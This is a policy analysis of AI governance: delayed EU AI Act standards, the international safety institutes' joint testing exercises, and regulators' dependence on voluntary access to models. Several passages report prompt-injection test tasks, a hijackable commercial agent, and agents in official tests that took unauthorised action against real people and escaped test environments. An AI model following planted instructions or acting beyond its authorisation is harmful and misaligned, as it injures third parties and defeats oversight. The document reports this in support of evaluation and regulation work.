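Under the October 2025 measures, CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then see each draft for information and final comments before public enquiry. If the enquiry was positive, the national bodies would skip the formal vote, and JTC 21 would deal with any comments in the next edition.

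The case for speed is fairly strong. Without a standard, companies have to work out for themselves what the law requires, and small companies are the least able to afford lawyers. The fast track keeps the main safeguards, since the public enquiry stays open to everyone and the Commission still checks the final text. CEN and CENELEC also describe the fast track as exceptional and temporary.

Critics can reply that the small group makes its choices before most of the experts see the text. Influencing a text during drafting is much easier than overturning a finished draft through comments. Putting off comments to the next edition is also riskier for a harmonised standard than for an ordinary one. If a commenter has found a real gap in the protection of job applicants, companies could follow the faulty edition for years and still have the presumption of conformity.

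The fast track may also encourage national bodies to vote no. Suppose a country likes a draft but wants one clause changed. If it votes yes and the draft passes, the change has to wait for the next edition. If enough countries vote no, the committee has to deal with their comments now. Nobody has shown that this is why EN 18286 failed its enquiry, which took place shortly after the new rules came in.

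The failure shows that the enquiry remained a real check. National bodies rejected the draft even though the Commission was pressing for what CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* calls "long-overdue standards". EN 18286 then went to the usual formal vote, so the shortcut saved no time on the only standard finished so far.

Drafting EN 18286 took 29 months, and everything from enquiry to citation took about 12, which suggests that the small drafting group could save more time than the skipped vote. But participants have the most influence over the text during drafting, so the small group also weakens consensus more than skipping the vote does.

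### The Ombudswoman's inquiry

Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the fast track is fair, because they cannot see who is drafting the standards or what was said in the meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained about this to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission detailed questions in September 2025.

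The complaint relied on two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in access to finished harmonised standards. Corporate Europe Observatory argued that the public should also be able to see the experts' affiliations, the minutes of meetings and the working documents. It wanted consultants to name the clients they represent and asked for rules like those for the expert groups that advise the Commission.

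The Commission replied that a draft has no legal effect until it is cited in the Official Journal, so the 2024 ruling does not cover drafts or minutes. It said that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. The Commission also rejected applying the expert-group rules to JTC 21. Those rules require experts to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which it said would exclude the companies that build AI systems and know most about them.

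The argument about conflicts of interest is convincing, but it doesn't justify keeping affiliations secret. JTC 21 could let an AI company's engineer take part and still publish the employer's name. The Commission also had little basis for assurances about balance, because it said it had no official statistics on whom the experts represent. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and the code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about one another.

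In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) acknowledged that industry still supplied most of the participants. A year later, citing the committee's survey, it said that civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half. But only 146 of the 195 eligible people answered the survey. Industry's share could be as high as 62% if just over half of the respondents came from outside industry and everyone who didn't answer came from a company. Some of the independent experts may also be consultants with corporate clients, which is why Corporate Europe Observatory wants the clients' names.

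Smaller interests also hold some positions of influence. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group that produced EN 18286. ETUC and a consumer organisation, ANEC, lead the group on inclusiveness. These posts give them some control over how meetings run, but finding out whose objections changed the text would require the minutes.

In April 2026 Anjinho wrote that important issues remained and asked for a meeting about the Commission's legal power to demand more openness (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). On 27 November she asked the Commission to improve transparency around how the standards organisations develop AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Ombudsman's requests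 are not binding on the Commission.

More openness could shorten or lengthen delays. Companies or countries that keep reopening the same point might be embarrassed into stopping if the minutes named them. But experts who know that outsiders will read their words may become more cautious and consult their employers before agreeing to anything. The committee could probably avoid most of this added delay by publishing affiliations and a record of unresolved objections without attributing every remark.

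### How late standards moved the law

The delay eventually changed the AI Act. The European Union cites late standards as one reason for the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation 2026/1744, because they made the rules harder to comply with than legislators had expected. The EU also cites member states' slowness in setting up supervisory authorities and arrangements for checking products, so the original dates might have slipped even if the standards had been on time.

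| Type of high-risk AI | Original start | New start | Postponement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as hiring, education and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Systems in regulated products, such as lifts, toys and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The Commission had first proposed starting the rules once standards or other support were available, with final dates in case these never came. Legislators chose fixed dates instead. This was probably the better choice, because companies that would have to obey the rules also send experts to JTC 21. If the rules could not start until the standards were ready, a company that wanted more time would have a reason to keep objecting. With a fixed date, the same company risks having to comply without a standard to follow.

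The postponement still leaves the public less protected, because it gives companies 16 more months to introduce systems that the Act may never cover. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the Act will cover systems already in use before the new dates only if their design later changes significantly. A company that introduces a hiring tool in November 2027 and doesn't change its design may therefore avoid the rules, while the same tool introduced a month later would have to follow them.

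Fixed dates also work only if people believe them. The EU has now moved them once, and companies may expect it to do so again if standards are still missing in 2027. However, JTC 21's work does not seem to have slowed after the Commission proposed the first postponement in the Omnibus of November 2025. The committee reported in its February newsletter that work had "accelerated significantly". This is only modest evidence that a later deadline does not reduce effort, because the committee was describing its own work and the October measures had helped to speed it up.

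The new dates are workable if JTC 21 comes close to its latest target. The Commission took about three months to assess and cite EN 18286. If it worked as fast on several standards at once, those adopted in December 2026 could have legal effect by March 2027, about eight months before the rules for hiring tools and similar systems begin. Companies would need most of that time. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* notes that they must audit their existing systems, set up risk management, prepare technical documents and sometimes undergo an outside assessment.

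If the remaining drafts take about a year from the start of enquiry to citation, as EN 18286 did, a draft that enters enquiry at the end of 2026 would gain legal effect just as the rules begin, leaving no margin. A successful enquiry with no formal vote might shorten the process to about seven months, assuming three for the enquiry, one for publication and three for the Commission. Companies would then have only four or five months to prepare.

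If the standards are late or inadequate, Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to adopt its own technical rules, called *common specifications*. In February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to do so, but might publish guidance to fill gaps left by the delay. Guidance would help companies, but it would not give them the presumption of conformity. The Commission said it would reconsider common specifications if JTC 21 delivered standards that failed its assessment, which put little pressure on a committee that was already late.

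The Commission would put more pressure on JTC 21 if it had a credible plan to issue common specifications on a set date, because the committee's members would lose control of the text if they kept arguing. It would first need people who could write the specifications. About a dozen officials took part in reviewing drafts in February 2025, and checking a standard takes far less work than writing one. The writers would also face the same lack of settled practice on accuracy, robustness and human oversight that has slowed the committee.

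## Joint testing between countries and unsettled measurement

While JTC 21's experts have to write down methods that few people have tried, the Network's members had no binding text to agree on and began by trying methods out together. Between October 2024 and July 2025 they completed three joint testing exercises, mainly to learn whether institutes in different countries could run the same test and get comparable results.

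| | Pilot, November 2024 | Language exercise, February 2025 | Agent exercise, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the tests | The United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore | Singapore and the United Kingdom, with separate runs by Australia and Japan | Singapore, the United Kingdom, the EU AI Office and Australia, with variations by France and South Korea |
| Models | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Several, under code names |
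| Tasks | School maths, reading, and general knowledge in 14 languages | Harmful requests in ten languages; hacking | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages; hacking |
| Main scoring method | Comparison with known answers | AI judge and human reviewers | AI judges and human reviewers; known answers for hacking |
| American role | Joint leader | Input on the hacking tests | Not among the listed participants |

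### One model, three sets of scores

The pilot ran for about two months before the Network's first meeting, in San Francisco. The three institutes chose a model that anyone can download and public benchmarks. They knew that two of the benchmarks were probably too easy to tell good models apart, but easy tests were good enough for practising working together, which was their aim.

On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Singapore's first score for the model was 89.9%, the British score was 94.8% and the American score was 96.4%, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). All three teams had shown the model eight worked examples before each question, and the American and Singaporean teams had used the same eight. The teams shared their code, read the transcripts together and traced the differences to how their software picked the final answer out of the model's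 text and to the limits on how much the model could write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

More than six points of difference had therefore come from the testing software. Singapore could easily have missed this if it had tested the model alone, because 89.9% is a believable score.

The gap on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes some unanswerable questions, had a different cause. Its F1 score combines precision, the share of the model's answer that is correct, with recall, the share of the correct answer that the model gave:

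F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The British team scored the model at 73.3, Singapore at 77.5 and the American team at 82.7. No team had made a mistake, but the American team had written more detailed instructions and asked the model to reason step by step, while the others used basic instructions. The British and American scores were 9.4 points apart, although the teams gave margins of error of only 0.4 and 0.3 points. These margins covered random variation between runs but not the choice of instructions, which affected the scores far more.

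The American score is closer to the model's best performance, which matters most in tests for dangerous abilities, and the British score is closer to what a user gets from a plain question, so neither is the true score.

### Ten languages

Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the next exercise, which tested whether a model that refuses a harmful request in English also refuses it in Telugu or Kiswahili. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, describe 699 prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. The institutes translated these into nine languages, producing more than 6,000 new prompts.

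Singapore ran the two models in all ten languages. Another AI model then judged whether each response was safe and relevant, and flagged refusals. Reviewers from each institute checked the responses in the languages they knew, and their verdicts overrode the AI judge's when the two disagreed. Safeguards were slightly weaker in most other languages than in English, but stayed within about 10% to 15% of the English results. Reviewers found the AI judge less reliable in languages with little training data, such as Telugu and Farsi.

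Translation also made scores harder to compare across languages. An English name left in a translated prompt mixes two languages, and a question about a Japanese media figure may be much stranger in Farsi. Because the prompts then differ in more than their language, a lower score in Farsi does not prove that the safeguards are weaker in that language.

The exercise also had a hacking strand, which the British institute ran with input from the United States. It used a public benchmark, Cybench, and an internal one from France. This time the teams agreed on their instructions to the model before they started. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that this saved time on reviewing the results.

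Results are easier to compare when one institute runs most of the tests, but this removes the check that exposed the faulty maths score in the pilot. Australia and Japan partly restored that check by repeating the tests in Mandarin Chinese and Japanese. Kenya reviewed the Kiswahili responses and wrote the analysis of them, but *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found no record that it chose the models, defined the measures or had any right to repeat the test. Kenya had a larger role in the agent exercise, for which it wrote ten new fraud tasks.

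### Agents and broken tests

The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) dates the agent exercise to the Network's July 2025 meeting in Vancouver. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the exercise and lists participants from every Network member except the United States, nine of the ten. (Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* puts the number of countries at ten.) The hacking tests nevertheless used a version of Cybench that the US centre had written. The American absence came within months of the change of government in Washington, but no public explanation for it has appeared.

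Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools such as a code search. Some tasks were openly criminal, and the agent passed only by refusing. Others were harmless, but a file or web page contained a planted instruction to steal data, and the agent had to ignore it without refusing the original task. The rest were vague or carried a hidden risk, such as a request to send a document to a colleague when two colleagues shared a name.

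The larger agent passed between 33% and 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one between 14% and 35%. Those figures depend heavily on what the reviewers counted as safe, and the reviewers disagreed, for example, over whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the two AI judges disagreed with the human reviewers on about 23% and 28% of tasks on average, usually because the judges were more lenient.

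The differences between languages are also hard to interpret. The Canadian institute scored the larger agent as passing 57% of tasks in English and 47% in Farsi. Each language had 156 tasks, run only once, so chance alone could produce a gap of about 11 points if the two sets are treated as independent samples. The French institute put the same agent's English pass rate at 60%. Neither institute explains why their English pass rates differ, though they may have handled unclear cases differently.

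The Canadian team found a more worrying fault in the measure. The agents sometimes resisted planted instructions better in Farsi than in English, but they also failed to operate their tools more often in Farsi. The team therefore suspected that the agents weren't capable enough to carry out the attacker's orders. If so, a more capable model would get a worse safety score in Farsi, even with the same safeguards.

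The British institute led the hacking strand. Three teams ran two other models on Cybench and an easier benchmark, Intercode. Each task hides a short piece of text that the agent has to find, so scoring needs no judge. The teams gave each model ten attempts per task and then changed one setting at a time.

Most of the changes had little effect on the scores. New instructions made no significant difference, and neither did removing one of the agents' tools, because the agents found workarounds. However, without the Python tool, one model used about 13 times as much text on Intercode and the other about 120 times as much. The choice of benchmark mattered most. One model solved about 68% of Intercode tasks but 11% of Cybench tasks under the same basic instructions.

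Raising the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, made Model E do worse and hardly changed Model F, according to the report's detailed results. The report's list of key findings swaps the two models. The detailed results suggest that the models may have differed because Model F had additional limits on its choice of words that Model E did not have. Two testers can therefore both report a temperature of 1.0 and still have tested under different conditions.

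Some of the test tasks were faulty. One told the agents to open a file called "encrypt.txt" when the file was named "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another required a download that opened in an ordinary browser but not inside the test environment, and both models failed it every time. A search of the records found signs of such faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. Some of those tasks were still solvable, so the faults don't explain every failure, but they probably made the models look less capable than they were.

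Small differences in method can have a large effect, as the pilot found, but these results suggest that some barely matter. Testers cannot yet tell in advance which differences will matter. The agent exercise is weak evidence that a setting doesn't matter, because it covered only two models on the hacking tasks and had wide margins of error.

### From testing to guidance

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, hosted by the US centre, and dropped "safety" from the Network's name. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that they also made the United Kingdom the Network's coordinator. The United Kingdom was now responsible for organising the Network's work, but it could not give orders to the nine other governments.

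In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement and five open questions, set out in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed, for example, that testers should describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, state how uncertain the results are and consider different languages. Few scientists would object to any of this. The questions they left open are harder:

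- whether each test should rest on a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm
- what testers should do first when money and staff are short
- what they should keep secret
- how flexible a standard report form should be
- how to test a whole AI system and not just the model inside it

The American account of the same document differs in emphasis. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) credits the US centre with founding the Network and promises that the centre will "advocate for U.S. interests" there. Members can agree on how to record a test result even if they disagree about the Network's purpose, which may be one reason the Network turned to measurement.

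The first guidance followed in July 2026, when the members met in Seoul. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) builds on the American draft AI 800-2 and is for outside evaluators who use existing benchmarks and have software grade the answers. It gives a useful answer to the SQuAD2.0 problem. Testers comparing models should always score them the same way, but whether to give them identical instructions depends on what the testers want to find out. To measure each model at its best, they may need to give each one different instructions.

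The guidance also addresses a common form of self-deception, in which testers adjust their instructions until the score looks good and then report that score. It recommends splitting the tasks into three separate groups: a handful for first experiments and, as a rule of thumb, about 70% to 80% for adjusting the method and about 20% to 30% for the final score. This works well for a benchmark with thousands of questions, but Cybench has only 40 tasks. The final score would rest on eight to 12 of them, so a single task could change it by roughly 8 to 12 percentage points.

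The guidance covers ordinary benchmark questions like those in the pilot, but not most of what the Network tested in 2025. It leaves out tests of agents, tests that try to break a model's safeguards, and the interpretation of results. The Network has therefore written guidance on the part of the subject its members understood best. AISI says agents are the priority for further guidance.

### A stall or the next stage

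The members ran three exercises in about nine months. A year later, AISI's account of the Seoul meeting described new guidance and plans for more exercises but did not report a fourth, and there is no public record of one since. Members may be testing together in private. The British and American institutes published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 that same month, but it involved only those two countries.

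The Network as a whole has not stalled. In February the United Kingdom promised more detailed guidance later in the year, and the members delivered it five months afterwards. They have also begun to address the open questions. Singapore's institute has written about testing whole systems, Canada's about what to disclose, and France's about priorities when resources are short. These are the views of individual institutes, but the others can now accept or reject them.

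Joint testing by the whole group has paused, and the pause could become a stall even though the members have missed no published date. They have a good reason to resume, because nobody has shown that the new guidance works. Two institutes could follow it separately on the same model and compare their scores. If the scores still differed by nine points, the guidance would need revision. Without such a trial, the Network could keep producing documents that its members agree on but have never tested.

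### Why shared tests are hard to keep up

A joint test takes staff time from each participant, but everyone can read the results. Suppose an institute spends 20 weeks taking part, and its work later saves each of the group's ten members four weeks. The group saves 40 weeks in total, but the institute itself saves only four, so a manager who looks only at their own budget will let others do the work and wait for the report.

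Participants in the agent exercise translated about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 tools, and people had to check the machine translations because a tool stops working if its name changes in one place but not another. Australia drew on five outside research groups, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). An institute with a dozen specialists and a queue of new models to test may find it hard to repeat an exercise of this size twice a year.

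Some benefits do go mainly to the country that pays. Japan learns most from the Japanese results, and without Kenya there might have been no Kiswahili results. This may be why the Network could fill two exercises with translation work. Countries have less reason to pay their share of tests for hacking or weapons skills, which are much the same everywhere.

Secrecy is a harder obstacle. A good test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon contains information that would help them make one, and a government may have classified it. Even harmless questions lose their value if they leak, because developers may train on them, deliberately or not, and the next model's score then measures memory. Members can lend each other private tests, as France did with its internal hacking benchmark, but lending one to the British institute is easier than circulating it among ten governments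 with different secrecy laws. Joint exercises have therefore tended to use public material on subjects such as school maths and fraud, although governments founded their institutes largely to look for more serious dangers.

Testing agents has become riskier as well. By late September 2026 UK AISI had disclosed that agents in one of its routine hacking tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In a joint exercise, an accident like that in one country could harm people in another. Partners will probably want to approve each other's security before a joint test, which adds an approval step for every institute that runs the agents.

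### Nine doublings in three years

Models may also outgrow a test while officials are still agreeing on it. One common measure of progress is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model can complete with a given success rate. If that length doubles every *d* months, then over *T* months it grows by a factor of

2^(T/d)

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts the doubling time at about seven months for 2019 to 2025. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) puts it at about four months for more recent models. A standard that takes three years spans nine doublings at the faster rate and a little over five at the slower one.

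| Time to finish the document | Growth if length doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 times | 2 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 3 times |
| 20 months | 32 times | 7 times |
| 36 months | 512 times | 35 times |

Suppose a committee designs its test around one-hour tasks, the longest the best models can handle when it starts work. Three years later, models could handle tasks of 35 hours (almost a working week) on the slower trend, or 512 hours (about 13 working weeks) on the faster one, and every new model would pass the test. The Network published its first guidance 20 months after its founding, which is quick for ten governments but long enough for task length to grow between seven and 32 times.

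The calculation assumes that the trend continues, and small errors in the doubling time compound quickly over three years. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours because it has too few long tasks. Longer tasks are also not necessarily more dangerous. Still, even the slower rate is a serious problem for any standard that names particular tasks or scores.

FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level maths problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, shows how quickly a hard test can become too easy. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the set saturated, meaning it could no longer separate the best models, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). This took about 14 months, while the EU's first AI standard, EN 18286,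 took almost three times as long to develop.

### Whether to wait

These problems support a reasonable argument for delay. A bad measure is easy to replace while only one laboratory uses it, but much harder once it is part of a standard. Companies will have built their testing around it, regulators will have used it to compare several years of results, and everyone who approved the old text will have to approve the new one. Developers will also work to raise their scores on the measure, including in ways that do little for safety.

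FrontierMath also supports the case against writing unsettled tests into standards. In June 2026 Epoch issued a corrected edition after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and Tier 4 shrank from 50 problems to 43. The 5% and 97.6% scores therefore come from slightly different sets. If a committee had written the 2025 edition into a standard, those errors would have become part of it. Similarly, if the Network had turned its agent exercise into a pass mark, it would have rewarded models that failed to follow a thief's instructions because they were not competent enough in Farsi.

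The usual reply is to standardise procedures and reporting, but not scores. In the hacking strand, for example, the two models tested in 2025 gained almost nothing when the limit was 5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) instead of 2.5 million. A fixed limit of 2.5 million would have suited them, but it could badly understate what a later model can do. The participants instead recommended that testers find the point at which more tokens stop helping and set the limit above it, which would still work if a later model needed ten times as many.

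Reporting rules also stay useful when benchmarks change, because another tester will still need to know the model version, the instructions, the settings, the number of attempts and how the software extracted the answers. The pilot's teams could correct the faulty maths score because they had kept their code and records. Waiting to agree on these rules makes agreement harder, because each institute will meanwhile build its own software and habits and will have more to give up when the others propose a common method.

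Governments therefore have good reason to wait before setting fixed tasks and pass marks, but little reason to delay rules for keeping records. They have some reason to wait on detailed procedures, because current advice on testing agents is based on a handful of models and may not suit later ones. Reporting rules cannot supply the risk thresholds that governments agreed at the 2024 Seoul summit to propose.

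## Dependence on the companies being tested

Anyone can download an open model such as Kimi K3, but to test a closed model before its release, a government institute needs either the company's consent or a legal power to demand access. Nearly all institutes depend on consent.

### How voluntary testing works

Voluntary testing begins with an agreement between an institute and a developer, such as those the US centre announced with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. When a model is nearly ready, the company gives the testers access, usually to a copy on its own computers. The testers run their evaluations and report privately to the company. The company then decides what to fix, what to tell the public and when to release the model.

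| Step | What the company can withhold or delay |
|---|---|
| Agreement | Its signature, or its consent to particular kinds of test |
| Access | The start date, the number of days, the final version of the model, or a version without safeguards |
| Tests | Its own test results, details of how it trained the model, or the model's full reasoning |
| Private feedback | Its reply, its fix, or a chance to test the fix |
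| Release | Public mention of what the testers found |

In April 2024 *Politico* reported that three of the four leading developers had not let the British institute test a model before release, five months after backing such tests at Bletchley. The institute was new, which may also have contributed to the lack of access. Later that year the British and American institutes jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

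Short access limits what testers can find. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites complaints from independent evaluators that access is inconsistent and lasts days, not weeks. If a full test takes a team four weeks, the same team can do only a quarter of it in one week. Government institutes may get longer access than private evaluators, but few publish how long they had.

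President Trump's June 2026 order on AI innovation and security told agencies to design a voluntary system for models with advanced hacking abilities. Companies could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Because 30 days is a maximum, a company could offer two days and still take part. Developers also choose whether to ask if their model is covered. Under the order, these provisions cannot be read as creating mandatory licensing, and Trump had already withdrawn an earlier version amid concerns about American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026).

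Private feedback can also distort what the public learns. Suppose an institute tests 20 models and finds serious weaknesses in ten. If the companies consent to publishing nine of the ten good reports but only three of the ten bad ones, a quarter of the 12 published reports will describe a serious weakness, even though half of the models tested had one.

Companies do act on some findings. In July 2025 the US centre found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could combine them with other tricks to take over the agent about half the time. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws within one business day. It had good reason to act quickly, because the flaws put its customers at risk and took little time to fix.

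The arrangement is more likely to fail when a finding would delay a launch by months. Suppose testers discover two days before a release that a model gives useful help with a biological weapon. They can warn the company and tell their minister, who can call its chief executive, but under a purely voluntary agreement the company does not have to postpone the release. If it goes ahead, the testers can publish their finding and risk losing access to the next model, or say nothing and keep that access.

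### Eleven evaluation bodies

Schwab and colleagues studied how often governments in 20 "middle powers" have gone beyond this arrangement. They define middle powers as jurisdictions that influence how people use AI but have no developer of the most advanced models. Their working paper, published in August 2026, covers laws, guidance, strategies and bills up to 30 July.

The paper identified 136 provisions on testing models or checking claims about them. Only six were in binding law, and only two of those applied to the company that built the model, one in the EU AI Act and the other in South Korea's Framework Act. The paper's abstract counts only the EU's duty, but its detailed findings include South Korea's. Ninety of the 136 provisions involved self-assessment, while 30 allowed for an independent third party.

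Eleven of the 20 jurisdictions have an evaluation body: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The EU AI Office is the only one with the power to act on what it finds. UK AISI has no legal mandate and tests the models companies choose to submit.

Giving institutes more power would solve only part of the problem, because most of the provisions name a kind of test without defining a failing result. An institute with the power to stop a release would still have to decide how much help with a cyberattack a model can give before it fails.

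These findings concern formal powers, and governments have other ways to apply pressure. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". Japan also requires tests from companies that sell generative AI to the government. The study leaves out national security rules, which may contain stronger powers. It also based its categories partly on EU law, so the EU was likely to score well.

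*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2026), a separate assessment of 24 countries, found a similar gap. It judged most countries better prepared in their institutions than in evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Both studies relied mainly on public documents, so they may have missed informal arrangements.

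### The European Commission's powers in use

Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A company with €20 billion in yearly sales could be fined up to €600 million.

The Commission normally starts by requesting documents and information. If the replies are not enough to judge whether a company is complying, the Commission can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also test a model to investigate a serious risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It can then require fixes or order the company to restrict or withdraw the model. A company under investigation therefore loses several choices that it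 keeps under a voluntary agreement.

So far the Commission has only requested information. Its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, met the scientific panel on 9 October 2026 to discuss the summer's agent attacks. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, the AI Office followed the panel's advice and asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their security, outside evaluations and monitoring. The Office had found the companies' voluntary explanations insufficient, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 被欧盟调查，若认定违反 AI 法案最高罚全球 3% 营业额*.

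On 6 November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. Virkkunen told reporters that the companies had filed incident reports but the Commission still lacked an overall picture (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). The Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. A legal duty to report incidents therefore does little about those the company has not noticed.

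Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites sources saying that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings as early as December, although the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. Four months without a penalty is too short to call a stall, especially while officials are reading the replies, but it also provides no evidence yet that the stronger powers make models safer.

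Lawyers dispute whether those powers cover the attacks. Some argue that they don't, because the Act applies only to models already on the market and the agents escaped during tests. According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official replied that the rules do not apply to testing itself but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could also argue that the companies had failed to assess the risks of their internal research. If the courts rejected both arguments, the Commission would have much less power over models before release, when a test could do the most good.

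The EU AI Act also stops short of requiring third-party testing, Schwab and colleagues conclude, although Virkkunen described outside testing as a duty under the Act for very capable models. The voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, commits signatories to using outside evaluators, with exceptions. In November, campaigners and researchers urged EU leaders to build the capacity to check companies' claims about computing power and test results, because the strictest duties still rely on self-declarations (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

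### The case that some stalls are chosen

A company that expects a test to delay its product or a standard to raise its costs has a reason to slow the work down, and it may not have to act publicly to do so. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that researchers who study only open disputes miss an important kind of power, which people exercise by keeping issues that threaten them from being discussed.

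The best-known evidence comes from Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), which compared two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago, which had several large employers, adopted air pollution controls in 1949. Gary, which depended on U.S. Steel, waited until 1962. For years the company did not have to campaign against controls, because local people expected it to object and were reluctant to raise the subject.

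An AI institute could behave in the same way. If it needs a company's goodwill to see the next model, it may never ask for a version without safeguards or for permission to publish a damaging result. The records would then contain no request and no refusal. The main weakness of the theory is that the records would look the same if the institute had lacked the staff to run the test. Crenson partly overcame this problem by comparing cities with similar pollution, but those cities could still differ in many other ways.

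Open lobbying is easier to document. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission to pause major parts of the AI Act for two years. The Commission publicly refused, then in November proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems. The committee writing the standards for those rules, JTC 21, was already late. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory reported that 55% of the 143 JTC 21 members it had identified worked for companies or consultancies. Some employers could therefore benefit from a delay that their own experts were able to cause.

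That is evidence that experts had a motive and an opportunity to slow the drafts, but nobody has shown that any of them did so on purpose. The outcome could also be explained by which supporting documents were ready. The duties for general-purpose models went ahead on time, although the companies had asked for a pause in those too. The Code of Practice for those models was ready, whereas most of the high-risk standards were not. If lobbying alone had decided the matter, the companies would probably have won more on general-purpose models. However, the high-risk rules affect many more European businesses, which may have made ministers more willing to postpone them.

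Governments can also choose a weak response. The political scientist Allan McConnell, in *The Use of Placebo Policies to Escape from Policy Traps* (2020), studied leaders who face pressure to act on a problem but cannot or do not want to tackle its causes. They may adopt a *placebo policy*, which shows that they are doing something about the problem but leaves its causes largely alone.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has several features of a placebo. It followed public alarm about the July attack, and the president who signed it opposed new regulation. The signers of the one-page text agreed to four layers of control:

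1. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised access to other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord names no common auditor and sets no testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can therefore pick its own auditor, whose findings go to that company's board. The accord also has no formal enforcement mechanism (Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). By 8 November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance, ABC News reports. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts this self-policing with the government scrutiny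 planned in June.

It became harder to call the accord a placebo on 3 December, when officials and the six companies set some dates. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor but may never learn what the auditor found, because none of the announced milestones requires a company to publish the results or send them to the government.

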